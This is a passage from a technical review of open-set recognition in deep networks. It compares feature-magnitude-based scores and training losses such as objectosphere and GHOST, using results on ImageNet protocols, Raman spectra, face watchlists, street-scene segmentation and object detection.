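| Maximum logit | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Softmax × length | 0.69 | 3.98 | 7.3 |
| Logit / length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Logit / (length + 1) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Suppose the vector of length 4 comes from a known class. The maximum logit and the scaled score would reject an unknown input with the short vector, but they rank an unknown input with the long, badly aligned vector above the known input. Dividing by length reveals the long vector's poor alignment but doesn't distinguish the short vector from the known one.

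The last row is van den Bergh and colleagues' modified PostMax, which adds 1 to the feature length before dividing. This stops the division from enlarging the logit when the length is below 1, as it often is with outlier exposure and the objectosphere loss. It also makes the score depend on length again, because it multiplies the cosine by length / (length + 1). This factor is 0.91 at length 10 and 0.33 at length 0.5, so the modified score penalizes very short features but barely distinguishes between long ones.

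GHOST, from Rabinowitz and colleagues, takes one pass through the training images to find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature dimension for each known class, using only correctly classified images. For a test input with predicted class c, it computes

s(x) = sum over dimensions d of |F_d(x) − μ_{c,d}| / σ_{c,d}

GHOST score = l_c(x) / s(x)

If the features of class 1 have a mean of (4, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 in both dimensions, a known input at (4, 1) has a logit of 4 and a deviation of 1, so it scores 4. The short vector in the table deviates by 3 and scores 0.33, while the long one deviates by 7.3 and scores 0.71. GHOST can therefore reject features that are too short or too long for their class.

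GHOST assumes that each feature dimension roughly follows a bell curve within a class. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this assumption and rejected it for about 3% of the distributions in their two main networks, but for 8% in DenseNet-121, an older network on which GHOST did worse. They advise running the test before using the method. GHOST also doesn't fully protect a class whose features have shrunk. If all of the class's features become half as long, the deviations stay the same but the logits halve, so the scores halve too.

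With some scores, shrinking an unknown input's features can make a detector more likely to accept it, which is the opposite of the training's purpose. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) examines detectors that use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features lie from the class averages relative to their usual spread. Halving the feature length of unknown images made such a detector accept all of them. It still accepted them at length zero, the length toward which the objectosphere loss pushes negatives.

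### Unknown inputs with longer features

Cruz and colleagues found that large, modern networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes produced features with larger magnitudes for unknown inputs than for known ones, the opposite of the tendency behind the 2018 losses.

They illustrate this with the transformer ViT-H. Twenty images of one known class had an average feature length of 3.48, while images from five unfamiliar collections that the network assigned to the same class had averages between 5.26 and 5.92. The average divided logit was 2.64 for the known images and between 1.49 and 1.84 for the others. Multiplying these averages gives logits of about 9 for the known images and 8 to 10 for the unknown ones, so the maximum logit could hardly have separated them.

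This is one class and a small sample. Cruz and colleagues report the same tendency across several networks and kinds of unknown input, but they don't give average lengths for each. *Mahalanobis++* supports their finding, reporting that natural unknown images such as those in NINCO tend to have longer features than ImageNet images.

*COSTARR* offers the explanation that many entries of each class's weight vector are close to zero. An unknown image can strongly activate the matching features, which lengthens its feature vector but adds little to that class's logit. The vector (0, 0, 10) from the earlier three-dimensional example is an extreme case.

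When unknown inputs have large features, dividing the score by feature magnitude helps considerably. With the Hiera-H transformer and OpenImage-O photographs as unknowns, Cruz and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95 for PostMax, 0.88 for maximum softmax and 0.80 for the maximum logit. In the small CIFAR+50 test, by contrast, the maximum logit outperformed maximum softmax.

It is unclear what decides the direction. Cruz and colleagues suggest the number of classes, since many small responses in a large network could add up to a strong one. Van den Bergh and colleagues found shorter features for unknown classes in cross-entropy networks trained on up to 151 known classes of ImageNet photographs, so large photographs alone are not the cause. The two studies also used different network designs and training recipes, and either could contribute.

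Feature length also depends on the kind of input. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) shows that features in a network trained on face photographs became shorter as the images became more blurred, but longer with more impulse noise (randomly corrupted pixels). Adversarial images, altered deliberately to mislead a network, also produced longer features than the originals.

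Cruz and colleagues recommend first checking whether unknown inputs have shorter features and, if they do, multiplying by the length instead of dividing. *COSTARR* warns that PostMax would hurt performance on such networks. The results don't consistently support this warning. On P2, PostMax raises the AUOSCR of the cross-entropy network from 64.9% to 68.8%, although unknown classes have shorter features there. Known inputs can be better aligned with their weight vectors than unknown inputs are, whichever group has longer features, and dividing by length isolates that alignment. *COSTARR*'s own results for a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 classes are mixed. With NINCO as the unknowns, PostMax handles 62.3% of images correctly and maximum softmax 67.5%, but PostMax does better on the other three collections.

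The finding means the 2018 losses can't assume a difference in feature length already exists, but it doesn't refute them, because they use negatives to train one. *Mahalanobis++* suggests that detectors based on feature length may need special training. If *COSTARR*'s explanation is right, much of the extra length may lie in directions that hardly affect the logits, where only the objectosphere penalty shortens a negative's features. Neither Cruz and colleagues nor van den Bergh and colleagues trained networks with these losses on 1,000 known classes, so their work doesn't show whether that shortening would carry over to unknown classes in such a network. If it didn't, the scaled score would be a poor choice. Its success in the 2018 photograph test is little reassurance because that network had only ten classes.

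### Combining scores with training methods

Van den Bergh and colleagues applied every score to every network they trained. The table gives AUOSCR on unknown classes as percentages, using the modified version of PostMax.

| Protocol | Training | Softmax | Max. logit | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Cross-entropy | 75.6 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| | Extra class | 77.5 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
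| | Outlier exposure | 77.4 | 77.8 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| | Objectosphere | 77.7 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| P2 | Cross-entropy | 64.9 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| | Extra class | 68.5 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| | Outlier exposure | 66.9 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| | Objectosphere | 67.8 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| P3 | Cross-entropy | 78.1 | 77.9 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| | Extra class | 77.8 | 78.7 | 79.7 | 79.6 |
| | Outlier exposure | 77.7 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
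| | Objectosphere | 78.1 | 77.6 | 76.9 | 78.3 |

On P2, GHOST raises the scores of networks trained with cross-entropy or an extra class by about four points, but raises those of networks trained with outlier exposure or the objectosphere loss by less than one. The objectosphere network is 2.9 points ahead of the cross-entropy network without GHOST and one point behind it with GHOST.

This is partly because training toward uniform probabilities already lowers the softmax score of many unknown inputs, which leaves less for a better score to add. But that can't explain why the objectosphere network ends up with a lower AUROC than the cross-entropy network. With GHOST, its AUROC on P2 is 86.0%, compared with 88.9% for cross-entropy, and no other score in the main comparison raises it above 86.0%. This suggests that the training removed information the scores could otherwise have used, as van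 den Bergh and colleagues argue.

On P3, PostMax raises AUOSCR for cross-entropy and the extra class but lowers it for the objectosphere loss, from 78.1% to 76.9%. Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute the drop to magnitude collapse. They also tried multiplying by the feature length, which should suit a network trained to give negatives short features, but they report, without giving figures, that this still hurt performance on the large tests.

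Collapse is probably not the only reason, because PostMax also hurts the objectosphere network on CIFAR+50, where the negatives look unlike the known classes. AUOSCR falls only from 96.2% to 95.6%, but CCR at an FPR of 0.001 falls from 70.2% to 53.5%. A simpler explanation for this case is that the loss trains a difference in length and the division then removes most of it.

The results change again when few false positives are acceptable. On P3 at an FPR of 0.01, the objectosphere network with plain softmax has the highest CCR of any combination, 26.6%, and PostMax cuts it to 11.4%. PostMax also lowers the cross-entropy network's CCR, from 21.4% to 17.7%, even though it raises that network's AUOSCR. On P1, where negatives look least like the known classes, the best combination at an FPR of 0.001 is the objectosphere loss with GHOST, at 54.5%, followed by the extra class with GHOST, at 51.3%.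 Training that controls feature length can therefore work well with a score that uses it when there are few lookalikes.

GHOST also fails at low FPRs. On CIFAR+50 with cross-entropy, its AUOSCR is close to softmax's (90.0% compared with 90.4%), but its CCR at an FPR of 0.001 is only 1.4%, compared with 31.9% for softmax. A few unknown images must be getting extremely high scores. Van den Bergh and colleagues recommend length-aware scores based mainly on AUOSCR and operational open-set accuracy, and neither metric would reveal this problem.

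### The extra class at a fixed threshold

The extra class gains most from a change of score when the threshold comes from validation data. These are the percentages of P3 test images that each system handles correctly. They include results for OpenMax, which compares only the direction of the features with the class average.

| Training | Softmax | OpenMax | Max. logit | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
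| Cross-entropy | 78.2 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.7 |
| Extra class | 70.7 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 79.4 | 78.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 72.6 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 73.8 |
| Objectosphere | 75.2 | 75.4 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 74.9 |

PostMax raises the extra class's result by 8.7 points, from 70.7% to 79.4%, but raises its AUOSCR by only 1.9 points. AUOSCR doesn't depend on choosing a threshold, so most of the improvement must come from a threshold that transfers better to unknown classes.

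The extra output is a likely cause, because it probably lowers softmax scores more reliably for the training negatives, whose classes also appear in the validation data, than for unknown classes. The maximum logit, PostMax and GHOST do not use the extra output at test time, so the negatives influence these scores only through the features and weights that the network learned.

The classifier with an extra class needs a score other than softmax, but that score need not use feature magnitude. OpenMax does not use it and still recovers 6.4 of the 8.7 points. On P2, the classifier handles 65.2% of images correctly with softmax, 78.8% with OpenMax and 79.7% with the maximum logit.

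Van den Bergh and colleagues contrast PostMax's large gain for the extra class with a 1.2-point drop for the objectosphere loss, but that drop is in AUOSCR. On the measure in the table, PostMax lowers the objectosphere network's score by 3.8 points.

With a suitable score, the extra class has the highest AUOSCR on all three protocols, and van den Bergh and colleagues found that it also led on P2 with a Swin-B transformer. Its lead over plain cross-entropy is much less reliable at a fixed threshold. When each ResNet-50 network uses its best score, the extra class handles 89.0% of images correctly on P1, compared with 87.5% for cross-entropy, and 79.4% on P3, compared with 79.1%. On P2 cross-entropy is slightly ahead, 80.0% to 79.7%, using GHOST, which needs no negatives or retraining.

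## Uses where the task supplies its own negatives

For the CIFAR and ImageNet tests, researchers had to choose which classes would serve as negatives, but in some applications the task itself supplies them. A campus camera that looks for a few enrolled people also records everyone else, street photographs contain unlabelled pixels, and most regions that an object detector examines hold no object of interest. Such negatives usually come from the same camera as the inputs the system must later reject, so a classifier can't identify them by image style alone. This favours the entropic open-set and objectosphere losses, provided that the unwanted inputs in training represent those the system will meet later.

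### Raman spectra of pure chemicals

A Raman spectrometer shines a laser on a sample and records how the scattered light shifts in energy, which produces a characteristic curve for each substance. In *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach*, Balytskyi, Bendesky and colleagues (2021) measured 40 chemicals as a step toward identifying bacteria in clinics. They used 20 amino acids as the known classes and randomly split the other 20 chemicals into ten negatives and ten unknown classes, with the unknowns reserved for the test.

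They trained a ResNet-26 with the entropic open-set loss and with a variant of the objectosphere loss that compares the floor with the squared feature length instead of the length. The baseline was a softmax threshold without either loss.

| Training | Threshold | Amino acid spectra rejected | Unknown spectra accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold only | 0.99 | 7.0% | 10.0% |
| Entropic open-set | 0.93 | 2.37% | 0% |
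| Objectosphere | 0.91 | 0.26% | 0% |

Balytskyi and colleagues report that the objectosphere loss cut "inconclusive outcomes" by 89% relative to the entropic loss, from 2.37% to 0.26%. These outcomes are amino acid spectra that the network rejected, so the 89% is a reduction in false rejections of known substances. Neither network made any errors on unknown substances. Neither mislabelled an amino acid, so the drop in rejections raised CCR from 97.6% to 99.7%. Balytskyi and colleagues also tried an extra class and found that it mixed unknown spectra with amino acids, but they give no separate error rates for it.

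The comparison between the two losses is not quite fair. Balytskyi and colleagues chose the weight and floor of the objectosphere loss to minimize the number of amino acid spectra rejected, which is also the result they report. They describe a training set and a test set but no separate validation set. The entropic loss has no such settings to tune.

The test was also easy, because a test spectrum can come from the same sample as a training spectrum, at a point half a micrometre away. Each map has 10,000 measurement points in a square 50 micrometres wide, and five sixths of the spectra went into training.

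At least six of the ten unknown substances are structurally related to a negative. Potato starch and maltose are made of glucose units, as is the negative laminarin. Sodium dodecylsulfate and 1-decanesulfonic acid have long carbon chains much like that of lauric acid, a negative. Sodium deoxycholate and the detergent CHAPS share a steroid skeleton with the hormones progesterone and beta estradiol, both negatives. Related molecules need not have similar spectra, but holding out whole families, such as all the steroids, would be a stricter test. None of the unknowns was another amino acid, which is probably the hardest kind of substance to reject here.

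### Faces that are not on the watchlist

A watchlist system compares each face a camera detects with a gallery of enrolled people and raises an alarm if it finds a match. Most passers-by are not enrolled, so the system needs a very low FPR. Vareto and colleagues put a small adapter network on top of an existing face recognizer and trained it with enrolled people as the known classes and other people's faces as negatives.

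Besides the two 2018 losses, they tested their own maximal entropy loss. It keeps the uniform target for negatives but subtracts a margin from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy for a known face. With their margin of 0.4, the logits (4, 2, 0) become (3.6, 2, 0) if the first class is correct. That class's probability drops from 0.87 to 0.81 and the loss rises from 0.14 to 0.21, so the network has to raise the correct person's logit further above the others to get the same loss.

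The most natural source of negatives was UCCS, a set of surveillance photographs from a university campus. It has about 20 images of each of 1,085 enrolled people, and the negatives are unenrolled people photographed by the same cameras. The unknown inputs are more faces of unenrolled people, plus image regions that the face detector mistook for faces. The labels don't identify the unenrolled people, so some of them may appear in both the training and test sets.

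The known people came from one gallery of IJB-C, a collection of photographs and video frames, and the unknown people came from another. The negatives came from LFW, a separate collection of mostly good-quality portraits, so the unknown people were absent from training. The table shows CCR in percent with ArcFace, generally the strongest of the three recognizers tested.

| Training of the adapter | UCCS, FPR 0.001 | UCCS, FPR 0.01 | IJB-C, FPR 0.001 | IJB-C, FPR 0.01 |
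|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 35.1 | 70.1 | 39.4 | 77.2 |
| Cross-entropy, no negatives | 31.3 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 44.9 |
| Extra class | 32.7 | 67.1 | 28.2 | 38.8 |
| Entropic open-set | 34.3 | 71.3 | 36.3 | 69.2 |
| Objectosphere | 33.6 | 72.4 | 38.4 | 54.0 |
| Maximal entropy | 36.1 | 73.3 | 41.0 | 70.6 |

On UCCS at an FPR of 0.01, both 2018 losses beat the extra class by four or five points but the untouched recognizer by only one or two. At an FPR of 0.001, which is closer to what a watchlist needs, they do slightly worse than the untouched recognizer. With an older recognizer, VGGFace2, the gain is larger, and the entropic loss raises CCR at an FPR of 0.01 from 44.9% to 57.2%. Most of that improvement comes from adapting to campus photographs, since an adapter trained without negatives reaches 54.7%.

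On IJB-C at an FPR of 0.01, every adapter makes results worse than using none. Vareto and colleagues attribute this to a difference in quality between the enrolled photographs, which are mostly good stills, and the test images, many of which are blurred video frames. Using LFW portraits as negatives reduces the harm but does not eliminate it, with the entropic loss scoring 24 points higher than cross-entropy without negatives. Adding the length penalty lowers the score by another 15 points.

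Vareto and colleagues then replaced the LFW portraits with faces from the second IJB-C gallery. The adapters trained with these negatives beat the unmodified recognizer, and feature length separated known from unknown faces better. However, the people in that gallery are also the unknown people in the test, so the experiment measures how well the network rejects people it has already learned to reject. Vareto and colleagues say real watchlists would almost never have this overlap.

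A test within LFW is cleaner because its 602 known, 1,070 negative and 4,096 unknown people are all different but come from one source. With VGGFace2 at an FPR of 0.01, an adapter trained with the objectosphere loss has a CCR of 83.9%, compared with 78.2% for cross-entropy and 74.6% for the extra class. With only three training images per person, the losses improve the adapter, but the recognizer does better without one, reaching a CCR of 90.9%.

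### Unlabelled pixels in street scenes

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Cityscapes, a standard set of street photographs, has 19 classes, including road, car and person, and its annotators marked the remaining pixels as "void". *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (Sodano, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) used the void pixels as negatives.

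One branch of the ContMAV network produces a vector of 19 numbers for each pixel. The branch's loss penalizes the vector's squared length for void pixels, and any shortfall of the squared length below ξ = 1 for known pixels. A second, contrastive loss term pulls each known class toward its own direction at length 1. The branch has no uniform-probability term, so it uses the length penalty without the entropic open-set loss. At test time, a pixel's score for being unknown is 1 minus the vector's squared length, or zero if the length exceeds 1. ContMAV averages this score with one from another branch, which measures how far the pixel lies from the known class averages.

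Sodano and colleagues report that on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public test with objects outside the Cityscapes classes, the network wrongly flagged 3.8% of ordinary pixels as unknown when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the unknown pixels. The best listed method that also used no outside data wrongly flagged 6.9%. Segmentation of the known classes worsened only slightly, with the average overlap between predicted and true regions falling from 71.1% to 70.8%.

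A second test, BDDAnomaly, excludes every image containing a train, motorcycle or bicycle from the training data, so these classes are truly unknown. ContMAV had a false alarm rate of 6.9% and an AUPR of 96.1%. The best baseline's AUPR was only 5.4%, a suspiciously large gap. When bicycles count as a known class, the AUPR of the maximum softmax baseline rises from 3.7% to 80.1%, which suggests that the two sets of baseline figures come from different evaluations. On that version of the test, ContMAV's AUPR is 92.9% and the best baseline's is 82.8%, a more plausible gap. A background class reaches 75.3%.

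Adding the length-trained branch to the rest of ContMAV cut the false-alarm rate on BDDAnomaly from 55.8% to 6.9%. The branch alone had a rate of 69.7%, so it is useful mainly in combination with the rest. The comparison adds the contrastive loss and the length penalty together, so it can't separate their effects. The result also depends heavily on ξ. Raising it from 1 to 1.25 brought the rate back up to 55.2%, because the two terms then pull known features toward different lengths.

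Sodano, Magistri and colleagues (2024) followed this in *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* with Con2MAV, which applies the length penalty to a wider feature layer, and a new test set, PANIC. They explain that the void areas of Cityscapes contain real objects, such as garbage bins and parking meters. PANIC's hidden test leaves out all such classes and uses objects absent from training, including electric scooters and forklifts.

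| Test | False alarms, ContMAV | False alarms, Con2MAV |
|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| BDDAnomaly | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| PANIC, hidden test | 66.4% | 35.3% |

Sodano and colleagues attribute the poor results on PANIC to the variety of its unknown objects, though the change of camera may also contribute. Scores on the garbage bins and parking meters would show how much performance depends on a class having appeared among the void pixels in training, but their PANIC tables cover only the hidden test.

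Sodano and colleagues acknowledge that the length penalty would have no negatives to train on if every pixel in the dataset were labelled.

### Image regions without a labelled object

An object detector proposes many regions of an image and assigns those that match no labelled object to an extra class, the background.

*Fast and Automatic Object Registration for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Manufacturing* describes a test of the objectosphere loss inside such a detector, for a robot that sorts plastic fruit. The known classes were apple, tomato and lime. The negatives were background regions and two images each of 20 other objects, and the unknown classes were ficus and kiwi. The loss followed the 2018 formula with ξ = 300 and λ = 0.0001, plus a penalty on the distance between a known object's features and its class average.

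With the ordinary loss, the detector labelled most of the ficus and kiwi as known fruit, mainly apples, with scores above 80%. With the new loss, it detected a kiwi only once and ficus less often. The test had just 59 images, and the paper gives no error rates. Training also lasted 30 passes with the ordinary loss but 20 with the new one, so part of the difference could come from shorter training.

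Background regions can contain unlabelled objects. An unlabelled pedestrian is harmful, because it trains the network to shorten the features of a known class. An unlabelled traffic cone is a useful negative if the detector only has to avoid calling it a pedestrian. But a self-driving car must also notice the cone, and the objectosphere loss pushes cones and empty road toward the same short features.

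Work on detecting unknown objects therefore treats the background differently. The detector in *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) picks out the unlabelled regions most likely to contain an object and trains on them as a separate "unknown" class. The detector in *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) learns from points inside labelled objects to predict how well a proposed box is centred on an object, so it does not have to classify regions as unknown or background.

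*Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) uses feature magnitude to find unknown objects but does not train the detector to change that magnitude. It takes a detector already trained on 80 classes and computes a "negative-aware norm" for each proposed box, which is the sum of the absolute values in the feature vector divided by the number of positive entries. The vectors (3, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same sum, but their norms are 2 and 1. A small classifier then combines the norm with the detector's confidence and the box's size and position to estimate whether the box contains any object. This classifier is trained on about 400 images in which both known and unknown objects are labeled.

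In this detector, the feature norms of unknown objects are closer to those of known objects than to those of background. The norm therefore indicates whether an object is present more than whether it is familiar, whereas the objectosphere loss is meant to give unknown objects features with small norms. Using the norm improves detection only modestly. On 890 test images containing 1,853 unknown objects, the full system found 39.2% of the unknown objects, compared with 37.4% without the norm. Many of these objects may have appeared, unlabelled, in the detector's training photographs.

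### What the successful cases share

The losses did best on Raman spectra, on campus faces at an FPR of 0.01 and on street scenes other than PANIC. For the spectra and faces, the negatives came from the same instrument as the unwanted test inputs, and for the street scenes they at least came from similar photographs. The known classes were also fairly easy to separate from the negatives. An ordinary network trained on all 40 chemicals identified 99.99% of spectra correctly after a vote over five runs, and the face recognizers could already tell most people apart. On P2 and P3, by contrast, van den Bergh and colleagues found that lookalike negatives shrink the features of known classes.

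Some of the success may also come from overlap between the negatives and the test data, where related chemicals or the same passers-by could appear in both. BDDAnomaly is the best evidence that overlap isn't the full explanation, because its unknown vehicles never appeared in training.
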